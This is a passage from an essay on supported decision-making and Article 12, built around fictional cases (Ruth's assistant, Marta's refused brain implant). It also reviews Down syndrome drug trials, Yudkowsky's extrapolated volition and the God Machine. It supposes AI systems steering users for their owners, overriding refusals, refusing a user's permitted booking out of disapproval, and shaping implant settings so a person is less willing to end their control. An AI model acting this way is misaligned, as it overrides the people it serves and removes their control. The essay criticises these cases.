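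The Act's requirement of harm excludes many other cases. If 100,000 women took the tablet for a year only because of the reassuring wording, it would cause about 100 extra clots. Each woman's risk would rise by one in 1,000, and the company could argue that this is not likely to harm anyone significantly. It could also point to the Act's preamble, which says that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves manipulation. Article 12, by contrast, protects Ruth's own decision. If she would have refused the tablet after a fair explanation, the assistant has replaced her decision with its owner's, even if she never has another migraine. The Act allows heavy fines but does not cancel her purchase. She would need contract law for that, and a court would have to decide whether trusting an app amounts to trusting the company behind it.

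### Tests and safeguards

An auditor could detect steering by randomly giving people either the assistant's explanation or a balanced one and comparing what they choose. If 60 per cent accept after one and 50 per cent after the other, the difference in explanation changed the decision for at least 10 per cent of people. The groups have to be large, because a ten-point gap could easily be chance with 100 people in each group but almost certainly not with 1,000. The test also requires agreement on what counts as balanced, and it measures only the assistant's average effect, which may be quite different from its effect on Ruth.

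Many supporters already repeat a question on another day. Ruth's supporter could do this and also reverse the order of the options. If Ruth gave the same answer both times, that would be good evidence that the choice is hers. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because some people take a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

Another possibility, borrowed from Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, is to record which way Ruth is leaning before she talks to the assistant. A reviewer could then see whether its users regularly change their minds after talking to it. But good advice also changes minds, as it did in that experiment, so such changes would justify only a closer look.

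A second supporter can suggest an option that the first left out, and Ruth can tell them if she feels pushed. This works only if the two supporters are independent. Her mother and her aunt may both want her to stay where she is, and two apps with different names may run on the same model. Some people have no second person to ask, and they are often the ones who rely most on an assistant.

Slowing the assistant down would remove the persuasive advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, although the slowed AI in the experiment was still as persuasive as a trained debater. A designer could limit the assistant to one short point at a time and have it wait for Ruth's reply. This also suits someone who needs short sentences.

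A waiting period before a decision takes effect would let some of the influence wear off, but a landlord may not wait. If the delay applied only to disabled people, it would also be a new restriction on their legal agency. Consumers in the European Union, disabled or not, can already return most things they buy online within 14 days without giving a reason. A right like that lets Ruth make a mistake and then undo it without anyone having to prove that she was influenced. It would not help with an operation, which can't be undone.

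## Why enhancement choices are hard to support

Suppose a clinic offers an operation of this kind to Marta, a fictional 58-year-old woman with a mild intellectual disability. Surgeons would put an implant in her brain to help her remember names, appointments and conversations. It would also improve her reasoning, so she could follow a long argument or compare two phone contracts by herself. No such implant exists yet. Marta lives in her own flat, works two mornings a week at a garden centre and sings in a choir. A support worker called Iris helps her with letters and money. Marta refuses the implant because she wants to stay as she is.

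Ruth could spend a weekend in the shared flat to see whether she liked it, and the stay would change her very little. Marta can't try the implant without having the operation, which might change what she likes.

### Five kinds of help with one refusal

Each of the five tasks of support is different when the choice is about an enhancement. Iris can explain how long the operation takes, how often infections occur and how the implant affected other people's test scores. But nobody can tell Marta what it would be like to think with the implant, and given her reason for refusing, that is what she most needs to know. The nearest substitute is a long talk with someone who had a similar disability and accepted the implant, and another with someone who refused it.

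The clinic has presented two options, the implant or nothing. Iris could suggest others, such as a phone that reminds Marta of appointments, an implant that improves only her memory, or waiting a few years. Iris could also ask what Marta means by staying as she is. If Marta is afraid of the anaesthetic, facts about anaesthetics may help. If she fears that her friends in the choir would find her strange, she could ask them. Marta may also mean exactly what she said, in which case Iris has nothing to correct.

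Marta has already expressed a preference, so Iris only has to check that it is Marta's own. Marta's sister wants her to accept and her oldest friend wants her to refuse, so Iris should talk to her without either of them there. One more conversation on another day is reasonable, but a fifth would suggest to Marta that people will keep asking until she says yes.

Telling the clinic takes some care, because a surgeon who thinks the refusal foolish may write in the notes that Marta lacks insight. Iris could help Marta send a short letter in her own words, such as "I know what it does. I don't want it." To carry out the refusal, someone must also cancel the brain scan and make sure that Iris's hours continue. The clinic could note that Marta is welcome to come back, since accepting the implant later would be easier than undoing it.

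### Why later approval can't settle the choice

Marta's sister argues that Marta would be glad to have the implant once she got it. That may well be true, but it is a weaker argument than it sounds.

The American philosopher L. A. Paul explained the difficulty in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learnt any other way, such as what an unfamiliar fruit tastes like. It is personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. Having a first child is often both, and Marta's implant would be too.

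According to standard decision theory, people should estimate how good each outcome would be for them, multiply by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total. Paul objects that people cannot estimate the value of an experience if they have no idea what it is like. Even if they could, they would have to decide whether to use the values they have now or those they would have afterwards. Suppose Marta rates each life out of ten, and the figures are these:

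| | Life without the implant | Life with the implant |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's values now | 8 | 4 |
| Her values after the operation | 3 | 9 |

She will be glad of her choice whether she has the operation or refuses it, so she can't use her later approval to decide between them. Everyone who took a drug that made people content with anything would approve of having taken it, but that would be no reason to take it.

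Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, thinks such choices can still be rational if people give some weight to the values they will have later. In a simplified version of his proposal, each option's score is a weighted average of how Marta rates it by her present values and how she would rate it by the values she would have if she chose it. Refusing scores 8 whatever the weights, because her values would stay the same. If *w* is the weight on her present values, the implant scores 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*). With equal weights that is 6.5, so she should refuse. The implant wins only if her present values get less than a fifth of the weight, though other ratings could change the answer. The calculation also assumes that a 9 from the changed Marta means the same as a 9 from the present one, which nobody could check. Marta should choose the weight herself, because the decision is about her own mind.

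Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Marta's answer is no, and she can give it without predicting her future satisfaction, so her refusal is better founded than her sister supposes.

Education is the obvious counterexample, because it changes what people want and most of us still trust educated adults who say they are glad of it. But an adult who takes an evening class meets new ideas one at a time, can argue with them, and can stop going. The implant would change Marta's judgement without giving her reasons for the change. School is compulsory, but only for children, whereas Marta, at 58, has had decades to work out what she cares about.

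Other people's experiences can still help Marta. If people with the implant report headaches or say they drifted away from old friends, she can judge those facts by her present values. Their satisfaction is harder for her to use as evidence, because the implant may have produced it.

### A patient who chose the stimulator

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues, describes a real case of this kind. The patient had been treated with deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that pass a current into the brain, usually to relieve Parkinson's disease. Three years after the operation, at the age of 62, he went into hospital with mania caused by the stimulation. His behaviour was chaotic, he had delusions of grandeur and serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. The doctors found no setting that preserved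 both his judgement and his ability to move. When they adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed.

He could live in a nursing home without stimulation and with a clear mind, or in a psychiatric ward with stimulation, manic but able to move and look after himself. The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent in that state. He chose stimulation and was legally committed to a psychiatric hospital, as he wished.

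His position was better than Marta's in one respect, because he had lived in both states and knew roughly what he was choosing. But while Marta could gain reasoning ability, he gave up much of his in return for movement. His doctors judged him competent, and he decided that movement mattered more to him than being able to decide well. So it isn't safe to assume that anyone who understood the offer would want better reasoning no matter what they had to give up for it.

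The doctors got a clear answer by asking him with the stimulation off, but this relied on the capacity test that the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects. If he had demanded to leave the ward a week later, that wish would have conflicted with his earlier one, as Leila's did. Philosophers also disagree about what his choice expressed. Felicitas Kraemer argued that it had more to do with authenticity, meaning which state felt like his real self, while Walter Glannon discussed it as a matter of autonomy. In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) finds this disagreement somewhat speculative and notes that Kraemer relied on one patient's testimony.

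Leentjens returned to the case with two ethicists in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017). They point out that divorce and widowhood also change people's understanding of who they are, and that such changes are not wrong in themselves. For them, the important question is whether patients experience the change as disruptive or liberating. This is a sensible question for a patient who already has a stimulator, but it can't guide Marta beforehand, because she could answer it only after the implant had changed her.

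### Asking twice

Doctors can switch a stimulator off, which suggests a way to compare the two sets of values. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, imagine a woman with Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer whose stimulator eases her movements but lowers her mood. She turns down a difficult operation that might prolong her life while the stimulator is on, but feels able to face the operation when it is off. She passes the English capacity test both times, so the test doesn't show which answer to follow.

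Meier and D'Sa want doctors to offer to ask such patients twice, once in each state. If the answers differ, they see five ways to proceed:

- follow the answer given in the patient's usual state;
- follow the latest answer;
- follow the earliest answer;
- show the patient the reasons they gave in the other state and ask again;
- change the options until the patient chooses the same one in both states.

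If Marta had the implant, the first rule would favour whichever state had become usual, which would be life without it in the first week and life with it after a year. The fourth rule would let her read her old reasons, but she would read them with the implant either on or off, and Meier and D'Sa concede that there is "no neutral first-personal viewpoint" from which to compare the two. They do not choose between them, because that would require a theory of which self is authentic.

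The fifth rule is the most useful before an operation. Marta might want an appointment reminder whether or not her reasoning improves. If so, Iris can get her one without arguing about the implant. Marta could also try a drug with similar effects that wears off by evening, which would give her some idea of what she is refusing, though she could decline that too. Meier and D'Sa say that when a patient has capacity, doctors may only inform, discuss and recommend, and may not insist that she change a stimulator's settings.

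### Whether an implant can count as support

The clinic might argue that the implant is itself a form of support. Iris helps Marta compare phone contracts, and with the implant Marta could compare them herself. The Committee leaves the form of support open and wants it to build skills, so an implant seems to qualify. This argument would help someone who wanted an implant, because it would be odd for a state to pay for a lifetime of help with letters but refuse to consider a device that let the person read them alone.

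If the argument is right, however, a state would have to provide brain surgery, at almost any price, to everyone with a disability who wanted better judgement. In paragraph 34 of General Comment No. 1, the Committee says that states have an "absolute obligation" to provide access to support, and that they can't escape it by claiming a disproportionate burden. Support must also cost the person little or nothing. The Committee gives no sign of intending to require surgery, and its examples of support are people, interpreters, clear information and advance plans.

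The implant might also alter the wants that support is supposed to follow, whereas Iris supplies a skill that Marta lacks and leaves her wants alone. Under paragraph 29(g), a person must be able to end support at any time. Marta could dismiss Iris tomorrow. A surgeon could switch the implant off, but Meier and D'Sa note that inserting electrodes scars the brain and that some effects of stimulation may become permanent after long use. An irreversible enhancement therefore fits poorly with the Committee's idea of support.

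Marta's refusal stands whether the implant counts as support or as a medical procedure. If it is support, paragraph 29(g) gives her the right to refuse it. If it is a medical procedure, the Committee recommends in paragraph 42 that decisions about a disabled person's physical or mental integrity be made only with that person's free and informed consent. The Committee also notes in paragraph 19 that some disabled people want equal legal capacity without any support. English law would also uphold her refusal as long as she passes the functional test, which many people with a mild intellectual disability could do for this decision with Iris's help.

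If a surgeon thinks Marta refuses the implant because her reasoning is poor, and plans to improve it first and then ask her, he would be using the result of the operation to justify performing it, since her approval would come from the implant. Doctors do something similar when they treat a delirious patient's infection and wait for his judgement to return. But that patient regains the mind he had last week and can say whether they did what he would have wanted, while the surgeon would be consulting a mind Marta has never had.

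Financial pressure is more likely. Once an implant existed, a local authority might cut Iris's hours, arguing that Marta had chosen to go on needing them. Marta's right to refuse one form of support would mean little if she lost the others by refusing. The Committee also writes in paragraph 33 that respect for difference is incompatible with granting legal capacity on an "assimilationist basis", so a state may not make Marta's power to decide depend on her becoming more like other people.

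### Drugs for cognition in Down syndrome

No one has tested an implant like Marta's, but companies have tested drugs meant to improve thinking in people with Down syndrome. The condition usually results from an extra copy of chromosome 21 and is the most common identifiable cause of intellectual disability.

Mice bred to resemble people with Down syndrome seem to have too much inhibition between their nerve cells, and a drug called basmisanil reduces one kind of inhibition. The pharmaceutical company Roche tested the drug in one of the more rigorous trials. In *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled phase II trial* (Goeldner, Kishnani and colleagues, 2022), 170 people with Down syndrome aged 12 to 30 took a low dose, a high dose or a placebo twice a day for six months. Participants counted as improved only if they did better both on memory tests and in everyday functioning. In the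 placebo group 29 per cent improved, compared with 20 per cent of the low-dose group and 25 per cent of the high-dose group. Language and quality of life did not improve either. Recordings of brain activity showed that the drug affected the brain, so poor absorption is an unlikely explanation for these results.

The trial's methods also bear on Article 12. Half of the participants were adults. They consented or assented (agreed without giving full legal consent), and their caregivers gave written informed consent. The researchers could use a clinical rating of speech, daily activities, social functioning and "stubbornness/non-compliance" to count someone's everyday functioning as improved. Less stubbornness may make life easier for everyone in a household, but a clinician using that rating might see Marta's refusal as a symptom and could count a drug that made her more agreeable as a success.

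Memantine, an established drug for Alzheimer's disease, has done no better. *Current evidence on drug therapy for dementia in people with Down syndrome* reports that Islam and colleagues found no considerable benefit in a meta-analysis of three randomised, placebo-controlled trials.

A newer drug, AEF0217, has produced more encouraging results, though in a tiny trial. It partly blocks a receptor, CB1, that seems overactive in Down syndrome. The French company that makes it, Aelis Farma (2024), reported on 29 young adults who took the drug or a placebo for 28 days. Those on the drug improved significantly in communication, daily living and social skills on a standard scale of everyday behaviour. A test of flexible thinking showed only a trend towards improvement. The trial mainly tested safety, and it found no serious side effects.

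Aelis Farma later asked caregivers what they remembered. Of those whose relatives had taken the drug, 37.5 per cent said its effects met their expectations of a treatment, compared with 10 per cent in the placebo group. These percentages fit six of 16 caregivers and one of ten, and chance could easily produce that gap. The company says it did not design the study as independent proof that the drug works. Aelis Farma (2026) plans to test three doses on 188 people in a larger trial, which should give a better answer. The company had enrolled at least 74 people by mid-September 2026 and expects results by the end of 2027.

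### Whether people want to change

The trials measured whether people could do more, not whether they wanted to change. Goeldner and colleagues measured memory, language, behaviour and quality of life. Aelis Farma's later questionnaire went to caregivers, so it recorded their expectations of a treatment rather than those of the people who had taken the drug. Agreeing to join a trial is some evidence of wanting a better memory, but a person may also agree to please a parent or a doctor.

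Associations sometimes speak for disabled people and their families. Technology Networks' *Drug To Improve Cognition in Down Syndrome Shows Promise in Early Trial* quotes Down Catalunya, which welcomed the results for AEF0217 "very positively" because of their effect on quality of life. The association had collaborated on the project. The trial also lasted only four weeks, which is a short time to judge quality of life.

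People also disagree more broadly about whether such traits are deficits at all. Some autistic people regard autism as a way of being that others should accommodate, and many Deaf people see themselves as members of a linguistic minority. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that being physically disabled makes someone different but not, by itself, worse off. She limits her argument to physical disability, and extending it to Marta is harder because reasoning is useful for almost anything a person might want to do. Even so, some of Marta's difficulty with bank letters comes from how banks write them, and a generally useful skill may not be worth an operation to someone who already has the life she wants.

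Marta may have refused the implant only because she has adapted to low expectations. Garcia Iriarte and colleagues found that disabled people internalise the restrictions others place on them. But the same upbringing could also lead a woman to accept the implant, out of shame at having been called slow since childhood. Iris should take both possibilities seriously, because a supporter who questions only refusals is promoting the implant.

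### Where treatment ends and enhancement begins

Suppose a man with Down syndrome develops Alzheimer's disease at 54 and forgets how to make the breakfast he has made for years. A drug that restored this ability would plainly be treatment. The need is common. *Baseline Neuropsychological Characteristics of Adolescents and Young Adults with Down Syndrome* reports that Alzheimer's-type brain changes are universal by age 40 in people with Down syndrome, and that dementia begins at about 55 on average.

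A drug is harder to classify if it would give a healthy 20-year-old woman with Down syndrome a better memory than she has ever had. It would be enhancement compared with her own past, but treatment compared with the average for her age, because it would move her towards that average. Drug developers tend to use the second comparison. Aelis Farma (2026) describes people with Down syndrome as having "lifelong impairments" that its drug might treat, although Goeldner and colleagues also write of a way to "enhance cognition".

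Prevention further blurs the line between treatment and enhancement. *A meta‐analysis and systematic review of interventions*, which is about Alzheimer's-related decline, includes a trial of the drug acetylcarnitine in people aged about 19 to 23, decades before dementia usually starts. After six months, their intelligence, attention and daily living skills had not changed significantly. Recent diagnostic criteria place everyone with Down syndrome who has no symptoms of Alzheimer's at "Stage 0" of the disease. If Stage 0 counts as illness, a company could call almost any memory drug for people with Down syndrome a treatment.

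Marta's implant is partly treatment and partly enhancement. If her memory has worsened over the past two years, restoring it would be treatment. Improving her reasoning beyond its previous best would be enhancement compared with her own past, but a surgeon who compared her with the average patient could call it treatment. The same improvement in a successful barrister would be enhancement by either standard.

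The label may determine whether an insurer pays, and can influence Marta, since people tend to assume a treatment is for something wrong with them. It does not affect her right to refuse, because patients who can make the decision may refuse treatments as well as enhancements. Iris can avoid the label by telling Marta that she would probably remember more names and need less help with her letters, and that nobody knows whether she would still enjoy the garden centre.

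## Should an AI only support enhancement choices?

Suppose the clinic that offered Marta the implant also runs an AI system. It judges such offers better than she does, and better than Iris or the surgeon, and it rates her refusal as a mistake. The case for saying that the surgeon still may not operate, and that the AI should only support her choice, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Weaker decision-making skills do not justify removing a person's legal agency.
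2. An AI's better judgement is a difference in skill.
3. Overriding someone's refusal of an enhancement removes her agency over her own body and mind.
4. So an AI may not override the refusal, however good its judgement is.

The AI may still disagree with Marta. It can tell her plainly that it expects her to regret refusing, as long as it doesn't manipulate her, and then help her write to the clinic.

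### How much the premise about skill has to prove

The Committee's defence of this premise is incomplete, but Marta needs only a modest version of the premise, that a person doesn't lose her agency just because somebody else would decide better. Almost every legal system accepts this. A cardiologist understands a bypass far better than her patient, yet she can't consent to it for him. The English functional test doesn't require him to understand it as well as she does.

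With Iris's help, Marta could probably pass that test for this decision, so even people who would keep substitutes as a last resort have no reason to overrule her. The disputed version of the premise, that no lack of skill is ever severe enough, matters for people like Jess, the neglected woman with advanced dementia.

If better judgement gave a right to decide, an AI that judged better than every human would have that right over every adult, including the cardiologist. Such an AI might also make the functional test harder to pass, even if the law stayed the same. An assessor who has watched the AI weigh 200 considerations may start to feel that Marta, who weighed four, hasn't really weighed anything. Legislators could guard against this by tying the test to what an ordinary person would consider before such an operation.

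### Whether better judgement is only a skill

Parents' authority over small children doesn't rest on skill alone. It is temporary, and much of its purpose is to raise an adult who can do without it. An AI's authority over Marta would lack that purpose, because she is 58 and nothing she could learn would end it. This would be true even if the gap in understanding between a future AI and Marta were wider than the gap between her and a six-year-old, as it might be, and even though someone could argue that so wide a gap is a difference in kind.

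Some of what looks like better judgement by the AI is information it can pass on to Marta. If it has found that the implant's battery fails after six years, it should tell her. But information can't settle how much weight she should give to her present values and how much to the values she would have with the implant. A philosopher who thinks there are facts about which lives go best could reply that the AI might know those facts. But the AI would then be judging Marta's objective best interests, and the law generally lets adults who can decide for themselves choose a life that is worse for them.

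It would also be hard to show that the AI judges enhancement choices well. Suppose it predicts that all 1,000 people who accept an implant will be glad they did, and 950 are. The AI seems to be right 95 per cent of the time, but anyone could have got the same score by predicting that every patient would be glad, and the implant itself may have made people glad. The score also covers only volunteers. To test the AI's predictions about people who refuse, researchers would have to operate on some of them against their will.

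### What an override takes away

Under the Committee's corrected definition, removing a person's capacity for even one decision counts as substituted decision-making, so the clinic's override would count even if Marta kept all her other decisions. This decision also affects more than most, because the implant would change the reasoning Marta uses for every later choice, including whether to complain. A guardian who sells a man's house, by contrast, leaves his mind as it was, so he can still hate the sale.

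The clinic might instead deny that it is overriding Marta, because its AI could analyse her brain activity and report that she really wants the implant, whatever she says. *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* (Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov, 2026) examines systems in which a language model interprets signals from a brain-computer interface. A pattern associated with frustration might mean that someone needs help, wants a different task or is physically uncomfortable, and the system can't be certain without asking. The interface may also reduce a complicated state of mind to something like "yes" or "no", which the language model then expands into a fluent sentence that the person might not recognise. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov call this the erosion of agency in translation. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but if such a system has to check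 its interpretation by asking the person, the clinic already has Marta's answer.

### Who has to obey Article 12

The Convention binds states, so a company could argue that its software can't breach Article 12. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities partly addresses this in General Comment No. 1. Paragraph 24 says that states should prevent "non-State actors and private persons" from interfering with disabled people's legal capacity, and paragraph 52 encourages states to combat both formal and informal substitute decision-making. If Marta's care provider let an app accept the implant for her, the app would be making the decision in her place even though no court had removed her legal capacity.

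An AI also needs somebody, such as a surgeon or hospital, to act on its output, and the law can hold them responsible. The Convention offers less help in countries that have not joined it. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, signed it in 2009 but has not ratified it, so American patients rely on domestic law. In the New York case *Schloendorff v Society of New York Hospital* (1914), for example, Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every human being "of adult years and sound mind" has a right to determine what happens to their own body. The Committee objects to conditions like "sound mind", although Marta would probably satisfy this one.

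### An AI that overrides everyone

Article 12 guarantees legal capacity "on an equal basis with others", and the Committee allows restrictions that apply to everyone on the same basis, such as restrictions on people who are bankrupt. An AI that overrode all refusals, a barrister's as well as Marta's, might therefore not breach the article.

Few real systems would be so even-handed. Suppose 1,000 people refuse the implant, 20 of whom have an intellectual disability, and the AI overrides a refusal whenever the patient's reasoning falls below a fixed score. It might override 18 of those 20 refusals (90 per cent) but only 49 of the other 980 (5 per cent). The Committee also objects to restrictions that have the effect of treating disabled people differently, so the clinic would have to justify the gap. There would be no gap to justify if the AI overrode all 1,000 refusals.

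The Committee could answer that everyone has legal agency by being human, so a state may not abolish it even if it does so for everyone. The Committee's own exceptions for bankrupts and children weaken that answer. The equality objection therefore succeeds against an argument that relies on Article 12 alone. Article 12 can stop a clinic from overriding Marta while it respects the barrister, but protecting them both requires a right that doesn't depend on comparing them.

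One possibility is a right not to live under someone else's power. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Robert Sparrow uses this idea in *Better living through chemistry* to argue that people may be unfree even under a machine that would intervene only if they chose to act immorally. An AI that overrode one refusal in 10,000 would probably never override Marta's. But her refusal would still stand only with the AI's permission, and she would be no freer just because the barrister was in the same position.

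### Mental integrity and cognitive liberty

Article 17 of the Convention protects disabled people's "physical and mental integrity", but again "on an equal basis with others". Article 3 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights would cover the barrister, because it gives everyone a right to physical and mental integrity and requires free and informed consent in medicine.

In 2017 the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno proposed four human rights in response to brain technology, including rights to mental integrity and cognitive liberty. They define a threat to mental integrity as direct manipulation of a person's brain signals, without consent, that causes harm. The clinic would argue that the harm condition isn't met because a successful enhancement harms nobody. By Marta's present values the enhancement would make her life worse, but after the operation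 she would probably deny that it had.

Cognitive liberty, the freedom to alter one's own mind by technical means or to refuse to, avoids that argument because a refusal counts whether or not the change would do harm. It also protects people who say yes. If Marta's neighbour wants the implant and his AI supporter won't book the appointment because it disapproves, the AI has stopped supporting him. A clinic may still decline to perform an operation it thinks too dangerous for anybody.

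Such rights may add little for implants, since the law of consent already forbids surgeons from operating on a patient who can decide and has refused. They would matter more for interventions that don't look like medical treatment, such as a headset that alters brain activity from outside the skull or a substance in the water supply.

### When refusing is a costly mistake

Suppose the implant works only if surgeons insert it before the patient is 60. In two years Marta could no longer change her mind, and if she was wrong to refuse, she would lose perhaps 25 years of better memory.

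The deadline is a good reason to tell Marta about it, ask her again at 59 and look for a device without an age limit, but not to operate without her consent. People make irreversible mistakes about whether to have children, and patients who can decide may usually refuse life-saving treatment. It would be odd to respect a refusal that kills Marta but overrule one that leaves her as she is. A mistaken operation would also be worse than a mistaken refusal, because she would lose her own way of thinking, and possibly the ability to mind losing it, rather than miss something she has never had.

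The objection is stronger if her refusal rests on a false belief. She might be convinced that the implant would ruin her singing and refuse to consider that she could be wrong. An assessor could then say that she is unable to use the relevant information, and someone who accepts substitute decision-makers as a last resort could argue for appointing one. But many people turn down operations because a relative told them something untrue, and hardly anyone suggests testing their capacity.

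### People whose wishes nobody can discover

Daniel, who doesn't speak and loves his morning walk, has never shown any opinion about improving his memory. His supporters have no refusal to override, so they can't use the support-only argument to decide. They also can't base a best interpretation of what he would want for his memory on his love of walking.

His supporters could reasonably leave him as he is. Delaying treatment for his hip would prolong his pain, but delaying an enhancement usually does less harm, and doctors can seldom justify one as an emergency. His supporters could also try things they can undo. If he enjoys a picture board that reminds him of the day's plans, they have some evidence that he likes help with remembering, though hardly enough to justify brain surgery. If they leave him as he is, they are still deciding for him, and they should record the decision as theirs.

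### What Marta would want if she knew more

The clinic could concede that Marta's wishes come first but claim that its AI knows what she would want if she were better informed. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) develops a similar idea for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision from his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

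A helper could support Fred's decision by advising him to ask for box B, or by opening both boxes and letting him look. Handing him box B or destroying box A with a flamethrower would replace his decision. Yudkowsky's list also includes letting Fred make his own mistakes. Fred would be happy with box B because he only ever wanted the diamond. Marta, however, wants to stay as she is, so her disagreement with the clinic isn't about how to get a better memory.

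For harder cases, Yudkowsky proposes asking what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". To apply "thought faster" to Marta, the AI would model a Marta who reasons better and ask that Marta whether to operate. This amounts to performing the operation in a simulation, and it repeats the mistake of the surgeon who wanted to improve Marta's reasoning first and get her approval afterwards. A forum post, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in a puzzle about a mathematical game. If an AI imagined the hunter with all the scientist's knowledge and asked what he wanted, it might well get the scientist's answer.

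Yudkowsky foresaw some of these problems, and his proposal helps the clinic less than it might expect. He measures the "distance" of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are today. By that measure Marta's is more distant than Fred's, because he would agree at once and she has heard the explanation and said no. Yudkowsky thinks a distant, idealised self should have much more power to stop something than to demand it, so a cleverer Marta could hardly order brain surgery. He would also count only the desires that people want the AI to count, so Marta could tell it to ignore the cleverer version of her.

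He writes that between human beings, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter, but he makes an exception for genies. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was dangerous but granted it when Fred told it to stop arguing, giving Fred that genie would be little better than shooting him. A very powerful AI may therefore have to refuse some requests. But Marta has requested nothing, and imposing an operation changes a person, while refusing a wish leaves them as they were.

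A clinic that borrowed this idea would also be changing it, because Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate the wishes of humankind as a whole and preferred a few background rules to managing individual lives. One of his reasons was that an AI that extrapolated only the own wishes of infants and people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might find that they did not want what most people would call rescue. He speculates that humankind might define a range of acceptable minds and require anyone outside it to grow into it, though he doesn't say that it should. Depending on where humankind drew the line, everyone else's idealised wishes could make Marta's implant compulsory.

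The Committee allows a best interpretation only as a fallback, and Marta has told everyone what she wants, so the clinic could not defend its approach under paragraph 21 on the grounds that both involve working out what someone wants. The entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* on LessWrong, the forum where many of Yudkowsky's readers discuss his work, describes the aim as an AI that would "act in our best interests", which is the standard that paragraph 21 replaces. The clinic also could not dismiss Marta's refusal as a passing preference that conflicts with her deeper will, because her wish to stay as she is seems to be among her deepest commitments.

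### Letting an AI decide

Suppose Marta were undecided instead, and told her assistant, "You choose. I'm sick of thinking about it." People often delegate decisions this way. A patient who signs a consent form usually lets the surgeon decide how to handle anything found during the operation. A rule that an AI may never decide anything for anyone would override Marta's choice to delegate.

Suitable terms follow from the Committee's three features of substituted decision-making. Marta would have to appoint the AI herself. She would have to keep her legal capacity, remaining free to make the decisions herself. The AI would have to follow her will and preferences, not its own opinion of what is good for her. On these terms, the arrangement would not count as substituted decision-making, even under the corrected definition. Marta should also specify which decisions it covers and for how long,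 and a person or company would have to be accountable for the AI's mistakes.

Surgery requires more than this, because the Committee doesn't accept a substitute's consent to treatment. On a strict reading, the AI could pick one of three implants, but Marta would still have to consent to that one. Delegation is therefore useful mainly for narrowing the options and for small adjustments that she can reverse.

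Marta's authorisation should also be revocable until the operation begins. If she signed an irrevocable one in March, and in June told a nurse outside the operating theatre that she had changed her mind, a surgeon who relied on the form would be operating on a woman who was refusing. Leila's directive is easier to justify enforcing, because she would recover in time to judge the result, whereas Marta would judge the implant with a mind it had altered. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that people may not sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that was supposed to justify it. Giving an AI permanent control over one's mind comes close to slavery, though letting it choose a reminder app does not.

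Even a revocable arrangement could become permanent in practice. If the AI controlled the implant's settings, it might unintentionally make Marta more contented and so less inclined to dismiss it. The terms should forbid any change that could affect her ability or willingness to end the arrangement, unless she makes a fresh decision to allow it and someone independent has checked the likely effect.

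### The God Machine

The best-known defence of a machine that overrides people comes from work on moral enhancement, not disability. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu worry that as people's reasoning improves, a small group or even one person could more easily cause "ultimate harm", which means wiping out humanity or making life not worth living. They have argued for moral bioenhancement, the use of biological methods to improve people's moral motivation, and think it should be compulsory if it can be made safe and effective. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) gives the example of a greater capacity for sympathy, which should make people respond more strongly to good reasons for sympathy and would be useless if it clouded their judgement.

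Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, had gone further in imagining a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to do something grossly immoral, such as murder, torture or rape, and doesn't prevent petty theft. Savulescu and Persson accept that interfering with freedom is bad in itself, but justify it by the greater harm that victims would otherwise suffer. They do not expect anyone to build the machine. They also say that it isn't moral enhancement, because it doesn't improve people's motives.

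The philosopher John Harris compares living under the God Machine to giving oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu prefer a comparison with the law, which leaves people largely free, though they admit that the machine goes further because people can break a law. They add that most people would act as freely as before, just as someone stays in a room freely if she likes it there and doesn't know that the door is locked. Harris replies that she was not free to leave. Both claims seem right, and Sparrow's objection is about who controls the machine. When Harris asks how anyone could challenge or review the machine, Persson and Savulescu suggest an elected assembly, but nobody could overrule the machine on the murder or torture of innocent people, because it would stop members from ever permitting either.

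Others have argued about whether the loss of freedom is worth it. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes David DeGrazia's warning that "we should not exaggerate the value of freedom", since moral behaviour matters however free it is. It also quotes Bronstein, who doubts that moral perfection would be worth so much human autonomy. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* adds that people under the machine could not properly praise others, or themselves, for refraining from terrible acts. Similarly, nobody could rely on Marta's "yes" as consent if a machine could silently change what people decide.

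The God Machine would still not override Marta's refusal, because the refusal harms no one else. If she refused a drug to increase sympathy, however, Persson and Savulescu's reason for compelling her would be the danger to other people, not her decision-making skills, so the support-only argument does not address their case. Their opponents have to appeal to something like cognitive liberty, or argue that the drug might not work or that something milder might reduce the danger. Marta is also unlikely to pose the danger that worries them, such as engineering a plague, since she needs help with bank letters.

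### Enhancement in secret

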